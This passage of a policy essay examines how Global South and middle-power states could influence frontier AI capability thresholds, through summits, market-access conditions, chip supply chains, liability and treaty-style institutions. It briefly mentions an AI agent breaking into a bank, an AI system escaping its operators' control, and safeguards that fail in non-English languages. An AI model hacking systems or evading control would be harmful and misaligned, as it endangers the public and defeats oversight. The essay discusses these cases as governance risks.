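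France, with India as co-chair, chose a broader agenda for the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, although it would have been a natural place to present proposals for thresholds. In French Tech Journal's *Special Envoy*, the French envoy Anne Bouverot gave equal weight to reducing AI's risks and steering it towards good outcomes. The summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI set no thresholds. About 60 countries signed it, including China, India and Brazil, but the United States and Britain declined.

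The failure was probably due in part to the new American administration, which had taken office three weeks earlier and was hostile to international rules. Thresholds that the United States ignored would not have covered most frontier developers. Many companies had also published their own frameworks by then, so governments could easily leave the matter to them. No government faced any obvious consequences for letting the Seoul promise lapse.

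### From severe risks to access and languages

Bletchley offered developing countries less than Seoul later did. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU said that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety. For developing countries, they envisaged help to "strengthen AI capacity building", which the commentary *Bletchley Park* (2023) quotes. This help would address countries' lack of AI, whereas the externality argument concerns the danger AI poses to them. Still, the offer was fairly close to what many developing countries wanted.

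By the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, access to AI had become the main subject. India, the first Global South country to host a summit in the series, called it the AI Impact Summit. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an agenda that began with existential risks at Bletchley and became much broader. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) calls New Delhi a "decisive shift" from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits.

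The result that sounds most relevant to thresholds is the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. There are two, both voluntary:

- to share anonymised, aggregated data on how people use AI, as evidence for policy on jobs, skills and productivity;
- to strengthen the testing of AI in different languages and cultural settings.

The Statesman's *'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026) reports that the participating nations agreed to the commitments. It seems more likely that only companies did, since India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, credits them to "leading frontier AI companies" and Indian firms such as Sarvam in Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*.

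Neither commitment deals with catastrophic risk, though the second could matter for it. A brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI stresses the value of testing models in local languages, and the UN News Service (2026) reports that models can be "less safe" in languages ranging from African ones to Caribbean creoles. If a model refuses to help with a dangerous virus in English but gives the same help in Hausa, the safeguard has failed for the whole world, and a tester in Nigeria is more likely to notice than one in London. But The Statesman describes the aim as making AI work effectively across languages and cultures. The tests would provide evidence about thresholds only if companies included dangerous requests.

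At least 20 heads of state and government came to New Delhi, including President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil, according to *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026). Attendees found the summit open to far more people than earlier ones, but saw fewer of the senior politicians and executives who make policy.

The United Nations then opened the discussion to all its members with its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. UN News (2025) describes the Dialogue as a place to exchange good practice and develop common approaches, with a yearly report from the scientific panel. In its preliminary report, the 40-member panel warned of risks to mental health, AI's "potential use as a destructive tool" and the difficulty of controlling it, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026).

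Guterres said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That cannot be literally true, because the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus in 2024. But the figure is more than half of the UN's membership and gives a fair idea of how few countries the earlier summits had included. The Dialogue gives these countries a voice on AI in general, but neither it nor the panel is responsible for setting limits.

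### Who can test a model

A government with a say over thresholds would also need to know whether a model had crossed one, and few Global South governments can find out for themselves. Cooperation between AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced systems, began with the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), another document from the first day in Seoul. It lists its supporters as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. When the institutes formally launched their network that November, Kenya was the only one of its ten members from the Global South. India announced its own institute two months later.

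The poorest countries can do little even after something goes wrong. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). There are about 25 low-income countries, so most of them presumably have no team.

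Testing AI models is not very expensive by the standards of rich governments. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American institute's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of its British counterpart's, so Britain spends around $80 million. Getting access to the models is probably harder than paying for the tests. The British institute helped to test Fable 5 before its release because Anthropic allowed it to, and a Barbadian institute with the same budget might not get the same access. The UN supports 27 centres for building AI capacity in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Such a centre could pool a region's few available experts, but it would still depend on companies for early access.

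### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November 2026, Barbados and the UN hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. Gill explained the choice of host in an interview with Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. He said Barbados argues that the countries most exposed to global problems should not simply adapt to decisions made elsewhere but "should help shape them," which is the all-affected principle.

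In the same interview, Gill said that risks "do not arise only at the frontier", since any country can use AI without adequate safeguards or an understanding of local conditions. He is right, and a broad definition of safety gives every government something to contribute. But it also moves attention from the few companies whose thresholds matter most for a catastrophe to the ministries and hospitals that use their products.

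The organisers planned no negotiated outcome and left military uses of AI off the agenda. They expected a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts to attend. The hosts closed the meeting with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which asks governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the Global South's AI capacity. Xinhua reports that participants also proposed regional pools of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power.

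Guterres has proposed a global fund for this kind of work, with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* points out that the hosts' declaration names no donors and contains no firm promises of money. The target sum would fund an institute the size of Britain's for more than 35 years, so regional testing institutes would be affordable if the pledges came in.

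### A framework within a year

Guterres asked UN members to develop "within the next year" a framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot manage these alone.

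Gill described the framework as something that countries could use to build their own safety systems. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said. One advantage of this approach is that governments would not have to ratify anything, and the United States might take part without accepting the global governance that it rejects. Comparable tests and a common vocabulary would also be useful, because governments can hardly agree on a limit until they measure danger in the same way.

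But a framework that each country applies at home would give Malawi no power over a model in California. The promise of independent oversight is also hard to reconcile with the assurance that the framework is not regulation, because an overseer who cannot require anything from a company has to rely on its cooperation.

In Gill's account of how the framework might work, countries would identify the main risks, take measures against them and deal with the "residual risks" through insurance or by making themselves more resilient. No insurer, however, could cover a global catastrophe. Residual risks are also those that remain after someone has decided that the safeguards are good enough, and for a frontier model the developer usually decides. The framework might therefore help Barbados live with a level of risk it had no part in choosing.

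The year Guterres set includes a second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027 and a summit in Switzerland in June. It ends at about the time of the G20 summit in Manchester. Guterres will have left office by then, but according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, he plans to urge his successor to pay particular attention to the control of AI. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

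### Mottley's demands

Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados complained that small states often have no chance to share their perspective on rules that affect them. On stage with Guterres, she agreed that a frontier AI company should have to pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency. She wanted the switch to be "a condition of the sale".

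The demands for a kill switch and for liability address different dangers. A kill switch would help if a model bought by a Barbadian bank malfunctioned. The American order of June 2026 showed that a company can cut off its users within hours, and Mottley in effect wants the buyer's government to have the power that the American government used. But the switch would be useless against an agent that broke into the bank from outside, as OpenAI's agent did in Australia, because Barbados would not be its customer. Liability would cover that case, but the money would arrive only after the damage.

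Neither demand would give a country a say over thresholds. The switch would let Barbados block the use of a model on its own territory, but the developer could still build the model and sell it everywhere else. Liability might make the developer more careful, but the developer would still choose its own limit.

Other speakers seem to have addressed thresholds less directly. The minister for the United Arab Emirates spoke about local languages, heritage and her country's Falcon models, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). The participants' support for human control of frontier models probably came closest to a claim about thresholds, if it referred to the Finnish–Norwegian appeal for an institution that would convene states when models cross them. Yet Finland's minister at the summit, Lulu Ranne, warned against regulating AI to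 death and handing the advantage to competitors in Perussuomalaisten eduskuntaryhmä's *Ministeri Ranne tekoälyn turvallisuutta edistävässä YK:n huippukokouksessa* (2026).

Guterres said in Bridgetown that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". A threshold could follow from that principle, but he did not say who should apply it. In September he had asked for a shared understanding of when increasingly powerful systems need stronger safeguards, which is close to the definition of a capability threshold. He wanted the countries with the most advanced AI to agree on some common guardrails, and hoped for a later summit with "everybody on board". Starting with those countries suits an emergency, since they could act fastest, but other governments would join after the first limits were in place.

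### Four governments with different aims

India, Brazil, Kenya and Barbados all want a larger part in AI governance, but they want it for different purposes:

| Country | Seoul statement on thresholds | What its government has sought |
|---|---|---|
| India | Signed | Wide access, a strong AI industry of its own and a "Global South-led perspective" on governance |
| Brazil | Did not sign | A central role for the UN, and binding rules on autonomous weapons |
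| Kenya | Signed | A place in the institute network, and an institution that meets when models cross thresholds |
| Barbados | Did not sign | Liability, a kill switch, and local infrastructure, data and training |

India has the most to lose from strict limits. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) reports that Vaishnaw describes India's strategy as one of democratisation, scale and sovereignty, covering everything from applications to energy. During its own summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains that aims to counter China's AI efforts, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Nine months later, it voted for Russia's draft resolution against the monopolisation of AI. Both choices suit a government that wants technology from as many sources as possible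 and whose companies may one day reach the frontier.

Brazil is more willing to accept binding law, but mainly for weapons. In November, it and six other states formally proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons. When Brazil chaired the BRICS group of emerging economies in 2025, the group's leaders called for AI governance centred on the UN. That would give Brazil the same single vote as the United States and China, but it does not show how dangerous a model Brazil would allow.

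Kenya has come closest to claiming a role in setting the thresholds. It signed the Seoul statement, joined the institute network and supported the September appeal when it opened. None of these steps commits a developer to a limit. But Kenya is the only one of the four that has supported both joint testing and an international response to a crossed threshold, and any serious limit would need both.

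Even small islands disagree about what to ask for first. Sebastian Bastian, a Bahamian minister, wants small island states to take part in global AI projects from the outset, and warns that access will mean little if they lack the capacity to use the technology (The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026)). The Caribbean Telecommunications Union wants a common regional framework for developing and using AI, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Caribbean charts united course for artificial intelligence* (2026). The islands and their allies have no number for AI like the 1.5°C they could rally around in the climate talks.

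### Why access often comes first

A poor country has good reasons to put access ahead of catastrophic risk. A health minister in Malawi can see patients go without a diagnosis today, while experts disagree about the probability of an AI disaster. Malawi also has few diplomats. A year of their work might win the country a share of a regional computing pool but would hardly change where OpenAI sets a threshold. If other countries made the threshold safer, Malawi would benefit whether or not it had helped. It can therefore be rational for each poor government to concentrate on access even if all of them would gain from better thresholds.

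Access can also help a country gain influence. TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks* reports Mottley's warning that global inequality will grow if the capacity to develop and govern AI stays in a few wealthy regions. A country without engineers or computing power can object to a company's safety report, but it will struggle to find the mistakes in it.

Serious harm from AI may be close, which would weaken the case for putting access first. OpenAI has already classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham told Parliament that attackers had used AI tools to disrupt Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. A country without an incident response team would have coped much worse. Wider access would not prevent such attacks, and it could increase the damage if it meant connecting more public services to the same few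 models.

Some of the people who argue for access also sell AI. Brad Smith, president of Microsoft, told the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety", but that it had to spread faster, especially in the Global South. He may be right that poor countries are missing out, but Microsoft would profit if it did.

Countries' demands probably also depend on which officials they send. Vaishnaw is responsible for electronics and information technology, Bastian for innovation, and the Philippines sent its information technology secretary, Ivan John Uy, to Seoul. Officials with these jobs naturally think about connectivity, skills and investment. A minister responsible for hospitals or the power grid might have made different demands.

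## What leverage non-developer states have

Countries without frontier AI have their best leverage as customers. A coalition of large markets could probably make American developers accept an independent test before each release, because the test would cost them far less than losing the sales. The coalition probably couldn't make them stop building a model. The firms that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines have more control over the industry, but most are in countries that rely on American protection. Small and poor states have very little to withhold.

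### Access to markets

Under conditional access, a government lets a company sell a model only if the company meets safety requirements. The EU AI Act sets such requirements for any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and foreign providers must appoint a representative in the EU. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

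The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk and, as a last resort, restrict the model or take it off the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has apparently not yet fined a frontier developer under these provisions, but it has had these powers for only four months.

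But the Act doesn't require developers to get approval before they release a model. Most of the big American developers, though not Meta, signed a code of practice in 2025. Under the code, each company first defines the level of risk it considers acceptable, and the Commission can then object if that limit is indefensible.

There is older evidence that a single market can change a company's behaviour. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and brought it back about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, an age check and a way for people to keep their data out of training. These changes were easy to make, so the case is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would have given up a model to stay in Italy.

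President Emmanuel Macron wants to go further than the Act. Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) quotes him as saying that companies will accept audits and certification of their models before children use them. He added that France would promote a European regulation and push "the Americans, the Canadians, and the others" to do the same. In a video that the Ukrainian outlet Focus reported, he compared this to government checks on toys. A toy that fails its safety check may not go on sale, so the comparison implies that models would also have to pass before companies could offer them to children. He presented this idea alongside the Paris Call, but the Call sets no such condition, and Google and Meta still sell in France without having signed it. Certification for children would also mainly cover harm to mental health, which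 requires different tests from those for biological weapons.

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose a condition for market access that suits catastrophic risks better. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises their plan, in which India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would open their combined markets only to developers that accept mandatory tests before deployment and independent audits. These countries have more than 2 billion people and a combined economic output roughly equal to that of the United States, so no large AI company would readily give up access to them. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to agree on a common agenda before the Geneva summit in June 2027, though they concede that this will be difficult.

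Joint regulation by middle powers may be very difficult. *Capability club*, an essay from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, found that most middle powers were not interested in it and put innovation first. Its examples included Japan and India, which are both on LaForge and Orr's list. The essay appeared before the New Delhi summit and the summer's incidents, so attitudes may have changed. Still, Japan, India, Brazil and South Korea were not among the first signatories of the September Call for Control.

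The companies have many users to lose abroad. In September 2025 Anthropic said that almost 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States, and it does not offer Claude in China. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called India its second-largest market. But a country's share of users is a poor guide to its share of revenue. In 2025 OpenAI launched a subscription in India for less than $5 a month, compared with $20 for its standard subscription in the United States, and then gave it away for a year. Businesses also pay far more than individuals, and many of the heaviest business users are American. A coalition with half of a developer's users might therefore provide only a fifth of its revenue.

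Market access gives non-developer states much less leverage over Chinese developers. Several publish their model weights for anyone to download, and a government that bans the sale of such a model can't recall copies already downloaded.

### What a test would cost a developer

An example with illustrative figures shows how much a coalition could demand. Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $50 billion, of which 20%, or $10 billion, comes from a coalition of middle powers. Half of all revenue pays for the computing that serves customers, and the other half is profit. If the developer leaves the coalition's countries, it loses $5 billion in profit a year.

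The coalition demands an independent test before each release. The developer releases two models a year, and the tests cost it $100 million a year in fees and staff time, which is more than the annual budget of Britain's AI safety institute. Each test also delays the release in the coalition's countries by a month. Most customers there keep using the old model, but the developer loses a tenth of that month's sales:

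$10 billion ÷ 12 × 10% ≈ $83 million in sales, or about $42 million in profit per release.

Two releases cost $83 million in lost profit, bringing the developer's total cost of complying to about $183 million a year. Leaving would cost 27 times as much. Even the threat of a fine could be enough to make it comply. The AI Act's maximum fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion for this company, so complying would save it money if it thought the chance of having to pay was more than one in eight.

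A coalition that cares about a global catastrophe would want more than this, because a dangerous model on sale in Texas could still start a pandemic that reached Brazil. It would have to demand that the developer hold the model back everywhere:

| Demand | Yearly profit lost by complying | Yearly profit lost by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Test, with a month's delay in the coalition's countries | $0.2 billion | $5 billion |
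| Test, with a month's delay worldwide | $0.5 billion | $5 billion |
| A halt during which competitors take 30% of the developer's sales worldwide | $7.6 billion | $5 billion |

The developer would accept a short worldwide delay but would leave the coalition's market rather than accept the halt. Ignoring the cost of the tests, the developer complies as long as the demand costs it a smaller share of its worldwide sales than the coalition accounts for. A coalition that buys a fifth of the output can therefore make demands that cost the developer up to a fifth of its sales.

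This rule suggests that market access could secure tests, audits and reports, but not the halt that OpenAI's "Critical" level or a serious red line may require. The exception is when the coalition imposes the same halt on all competing developers and they all depend on its market. A halt is so expensive for a developer because its competitors keep going. If they all stop, none gains on the others, and each loses only what customers would have paid extra for newer models. The worst outcome for the coalition would be if one large competitor, perhaps a Chinese one, didn't need its market and carried on.

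The developers' statements suggest they might welcome a rule that covered everyone. At the June 2026 summit of the G7, a group of large, rich democracies, Altman asked for an "international forum" to set accepted standards for testing, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that he told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." Altman risks little by saying this while no such rule exists, but a government could quote it back to him.

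The coalition also has to convince the developer that it would shut its market. Suppose customers get $2 of value for each dollar they spend on the model. If the developer left and nobody offered a substitute, the coalition's customers would lose $10 billion a year, twice the developer's loss. The threat is much more believable if at least one good developer has already accepted the test and could serve those customers.

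### The chip supply chain

Frontier models run on specialised chips, and a few countries control the steps in making them.

| Input | Who holds it | What limits its use |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips | The Netherlands, where ASML is the world's only maker | The machines contain American parts, and those already sold keep working |
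| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | South Korea, where SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it | American troops help defend the country, and the American company Micron also makes the memory |
| Silicon wafers, light-sensitive coatings and the machines that apply them | Japan | Japan relies on American defence, and buyers can look for other suppliers |
| Manufacture of the most advanced AI chips | Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of them | Taiwan needs American weapons to deter China |
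| Gallium and rare earths | Mainly China | China is itself a developer state |
| Sites and power for data centres | Many countries, including the UAE, Norway and Malaysia | Companies can build elsewhere, and the best chips need American export licences |

In theory, control over chip supply gives a state far more leverage than market access. If TSMC stopped making chips for American companies, those companies could not train much larger models for years. But Taiwan's government would hardly risk American protection from China over an AI threshold.

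The Netherlands has the most exclusive product, ASML's EUV machines. It has already used this leverage on Washington's behalf, blocking shipments to China since 2019 after heavy American pressure. To put the same pressure on American developers, it would have to stop deliveries to TSMC, which makes their chips. This would take effect slowly, because TSMC would keep its existing machines. Refusing to service those machines would work faster, but it would also hurt carmakers and phone companies worldwide. The United States could respond by withholding the machines' light sources, which an ASML subsidiary makes in San Diego.

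Japan's experience shows how such leverage weakens with use. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime labour, Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three materials that chipmakers need. South Korean factories kept running, and their government funded the development of local suppliers. A government can perhaps use a chokepoint effectively only once, because its customers then start reducing their dependence on it.

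China retaliated quickly when the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, in autumn 2025 over concerns about how its owner ran it. China blocked exports of the company's chips from its Chinese plant, European carmakers ran short, and the Dutch suspended their order within weeks. China was more successful in using its own chokepoint that year. After it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, the United States agreed to a truce that included lower tariffs. Few other countries could have withstood American tariffs long enough to get such a deal.

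Minerals give poor countries limited power over AI companies. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and in 2025 it suspended exports, which drove up the price. But cobalt goes mostly into batteries and alloys, and AI companies could get by with very little of it.

Data centre sites also give these states modest leverage. According to ECFR's essay, the United States and China have about 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity. A host government can make permits and power conditional on safety rules, but a company that has not built yet will compare offers from other countries. The host gains leverage once the buildings and power lines are in place, because the company can't move them.

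The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would probably do better to bargain over their cooperation with American export controls than to withhold exports. The United States wants to keep advanced chips from China, which is much easier with their help. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict more chipmaking equipment, broadly in line with American rules. The next time Washington wants tighter controls, the three governments could ask for something in return, such as early access to models for their safety institutes or a right to be consulted when a model crosses a threshold. Washington could refuse and apply its own export rules to foreign products that contain American technology, as it has done before. But it would lose some goodwill and enforcement would be less reliable, so it would probably at least consider their requests.

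Non-developer states may gain bargaining power if AI becomes more important. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* advises middle powers to screen foreign investment aggressively, because chipmaking equipment, memory and manufacturing will become more valuable. If an American fund bought a key Japanese supplier, Japan would have less to bargain with later.

### Courts, contracts, testers and staff

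National courts can order a developer to pay for harm in their country. From 9 December 2026, updated EU product liability rules cover software, including AI, and let injured people claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. If the maker is outside the EU, they can sue its importer or representative. This would work well for a faulty medical chatbot but would do less to prevent a catastrophe, since compensation comes only afterwards. Enforcement also depends on where the company keeps its money. Most American states will enforce a foreign court's award of damages but not a foreign fine, so Australia could collect a fine mainly from assets outside the United States.

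Governments are also large customers. They can write a safety test into a contract without passing a law, and public authorities in the EU spend about 14% of its economic output on purchases, although AI is still a tiny part of this. InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026) reports that a paper for EU leaders included the question of how public-sector demand could support the European AI market. Macron wants European companies to get "their first big contracts", according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026). A year earlier, he told a Paris conference that Europe must "stop being naïve" and asked public authorities and industry to support European systems, according to Science|Business.

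These plans use procurement to help Mistral rather than to make OpenAI safer. The two aims partly conflict, because an American company with no chance of winning a contract has no reason to accept its conditions. The American government has used its purchasing power to loosen safeguards, as in its dispute with Anthropic over military use.

Good testers give a government another kind of influence over developers. If a respected institute published evidence that a model helped people make a biological weapon, the developer would face worried customers, lawsuits and questions from its own government. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to pool money for such research, share testing facilities and set up common systems for reporting incidents. According to Boursorama, Estonia and Finland also used a November 2026 meeting of EU leaders in Dublin to call for a joint EU system for responding to serious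 AI incidents. A developer can deny outside testers early access and keep them away from its internal models, but it can't easily stop them from testing a model that is on public sale.

States can vote at the UN to open negotiations or to request an opinion from the International Court of Justice. A government gives up almost nothing by voting, but these votes can't compel a company to do anything.

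Some people at frontier AI companies may be allies of non-developer states. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports on a June 2026 meeting in Ottawa, where a policy advocate described a recent trip to California. The advocate said people working on frontier models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had seemed "very concerned" about the speed of development and wanted middle powers "to step up to the plate". This is one anonymous person's account of private conversations, probably with people willing to talk to a safety advocate, so it doesn't show how common the view is.

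Employees can change a company's decision when enough of them agree. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought Altman back, and he returned within days. No foreign government could count on similar support in a dispute over a threshold, especially as employees who own shares lose money if a release is delayed. Governments can more realistically hope that a few employees will give them information. The confidential channels for whistleblowers promised in the Paris Call would help, though an employee in San Francisco would still depend on American law for protection.

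### Retaliation and dependence

The American government has shown it will use trade to protect its technology companies. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. In August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he believed discriminated against American firms. According to ECFR's essay, even Britain's "special relationship" with the United States began to erode when Washington used its lead in technology to demand concessions on trade and regulation.

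Tariffs could easily cost more than a developer has at stake. The EU sold goods worth about €530 billion to the United States in 2024. An extra tariff of one percentage point on all of these goods would come to about €5 billion, roughly what the developer in the example would lose by leaving, although American buyers would pay part of it. Since 2023, the EU has had a law that lets it retaliate jointly against such economic pressure. The EU has apparently never used this law, which makes the threat of retaliation less convincing.

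Dependence on American models gives Washington a second means of pressure, as the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. Within a week of that order, Japan Today reports, G7 leaders were discussing a scheme to give "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to advanced American models. Such a scheme could break up a coalition quite easily, because a member that stopped demanding tests might get a better model for its cyber defences in return.

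Macron replied that a cut-off would hurt the Americans too, since nobody would buy their AI if someone could switch it off at any moment. He has a good point in the long run. A hospital in Lyon that fears another order has a reason to choose Mistral, even if its model is somewhat worse. In the short run, though, most of the best alternatives are American too.

If a coalition makes frontier models safer, the countries that stay out are safer too, and they avoid the delays and the tariffs, so each member is tempted to free-ride. Companies can encourage this by launching first wherever the rules are loosest. Two members of the French Assemblée nationale have already complained to their government that companies delay or withhold AI features in the EU, in one case because of European standards. They seem to have had competition rules in mind rather than the AI Act, and Apple did cite such rules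 when it delayed its AI features in Europe in 2024. Voters who can't use a product available abroad will probably blame the regulator before they blame the company.

A coalition could reduce free-riding by agreeing that its condition takes effect only once countries that account for, say, 15% of the developers' revenue have joined. No member would then face retaliation alone. Members could also promise to share the cost of any tariffs, but this would take a lot of trust, since Brazil, for example, might have to help pay for tariffs on German cars.

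A developer state that expected AI to give it a decisive military advantage within a few years might accept much larger losses than any in the example. Economic pressure is therefore likely to be weakest when the danger seems greatest to everyone else.

### Buying access or building models

A middle power can try to become less dependent by building its own frontier models. ECFR's essay calls this the more secure route but doubts that single countries can afford it. It counts 73 leading models from the United States and China in 2024 and 13 from the rest of the world. The essay proposes that the EU start a "club" with countries such as Canada, India, Japan and South Korea to share research, computing power and costs. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) likewise holds that no middle power alone can match the two leaders, but that middle powers together can keep "meaningful technological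 agency".

The EU's plans give an idea of what technological independence could cost. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that the Commission is raising about €30 billion for seven "gigafactories", large computing centres for AI. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen says that "tech sovereignty" as a whole needs at least €500 billion of investment. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the gigafactory plan was stalling when the leaders met. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told them that Europe had all the technology and talent it needed and lacked only speed, money and coordination. The lack of money is a major obstacle, however, and Mensch's company would receive some of any new funding.

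Buying access is cheaper, and may be enough. Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers to insist on the same commercial terms as American companies, and hopes that most of the economic gains from AI will go to its users. It argues that equal terms also suit developers, because a bigger market means more customers and higher prices. Leicht suggests making deals with AI companies rather than Washington. A company that has paid for a data centre in Canada will lobby against an order that cuts off Canada's access.

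This advice makes good economic sense but weakens these countries' claim to a say over thresholds. A government that has signed a 10-year contract for a developer's models and hosts the developer's data centre will hesitate to shut that company out of its market. Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that safety advocates in these countries should instead work on protection against misuse and economic decline. He may be right that they would achieve more that way, at least at first. But better hospitals and firewalls offer only limited protection against a new pandemic virus or an AI system that has escaped its operators' control, so a middle power would still need some influence over the developers.

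Building a frontier AI company at home would also give a country a reason to want looser safety limits. At the G7 summit, Aidan Gomez of the Canadian developer Cohere urged democracies to produce "the second most capable AI" in addition to the most capable. A middle power could get some of the protection of a home-built model without joining the race by keeping a somewhat older model, perhaps from Mistral or Cohere, ready for hospitals and ministries. It would then lose less if an American developer left, which would make its threat to close its market more believable.

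### What middle powers and small states can each do

The EU's members already act as a bloc, but no other middle power, except perhaps India, could do much alone. A policy adviser at the Ottawa meeting said that if Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development today, "nothing would happen". A coalition that included the EU, Japan and India could probably get tests before release, prompt incident reports and access for its experts, but it is less certain that one would ever form. BetaKit's article also mentions reports that Carney accepted the idea of an American-led coalition, which would give the United States most of the control over rules meant to limit its own companies.

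A small state has much less leverage in this example. If it provides 0.01% of the developer's revenue, or $5 million a year, the developer loses $2.5 million in annual profit by leaving, so it leaves rather than spend $100 million on the tests. Pooling markets doesn't help much if the members are poor. Twenty such countries together would provide $50 million in annual profit, half the cost of the tests.

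Small states can require frontier models to pass an existing test instead of asking for tests of their own. Barbados, for example, could pass a law that allows a frontier model on its market only if the model has passed the EU's or a coalition's test. Complying would cost the developer almost nothing extra, and a company could no longer sell an untested version in the countries least able to check it. Each country that adopted the rule would slightly increase the sales a developer lost by ignoring the test. Caribbean governments could adopt the same clause together and use it in their public contracts.

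Small states that borrowed tests would still leave the pass mark to others. If the EU and India decided how much danger was acceptable, Malawi might well be safer, but it would have no more say than it has now. Small states' best source of leverage here is their number. A coalition that wants its test to be seen as a world standard rather than a trade barrier would benefit from the support of 80 or 100 governments. In return, those governments could ask for seats among the people who set the pass mark.

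## Institutions that could share authority over thresholds

Countries such as Malawi and Barbados can help set thresholds only if an institution gives them a seat. Treaties on the environment, aviation and nuclear energy, along with the existing network of AI safety institutes, offer five working models. Under the weaker ones, other governments would have learned more about GPT-6 Astra but had little or no power to delay it. A conference of parties or an inspection agency could give them power over thresholds, but only if the United States and China joined. Shared testing is the best place to start, because governments can begin it without either country and every stronger institution would need it.

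Applied to frontier AI, the five models would work roughly like this:

| Institution and model | Who writes the threshold | Who finds it crossed | Who can block a release | What protects secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to notify (Espoo Convention) | The developer or its government | The developer; a panel of experts in a dispute | Only the developer's government | The government may leave them out |
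| Network of testers (AI safety institutes) | The developer | The developer, though an institute may disagree publicly | Only the developer's government | Agreements between testers and developers |
| Standards body (civil aviation) | An elected council | The regulator in the developer's state | Each state, on its own market | The home regulator keeps them |
| Conference of parties (Montreal Protocol) | All members, by double majority | National regulators, with expert panels | The developer's government, which must apply the agreed limit | Members see results, not models |
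| Inspection agency (IAEA) | The agency's board | The agency's inspectors | The board, if the developer's government obeys it | Inspectors test on the company's premises |

### A duty to notify and consult

The Espoo Convention of 1991 covers projects such as nuclear plants and large dams that could seriously damage another country's environment. It has more than 40 parties, mostly in Europe, and is binding, unlike the International Law Commission's articles. A government that plans to authorise such a project must notify the endangered state no later than it informs its own public. It then sends an assessment, hears comments from the other government and its people, and explains its final decision, on which the other state has no vote.

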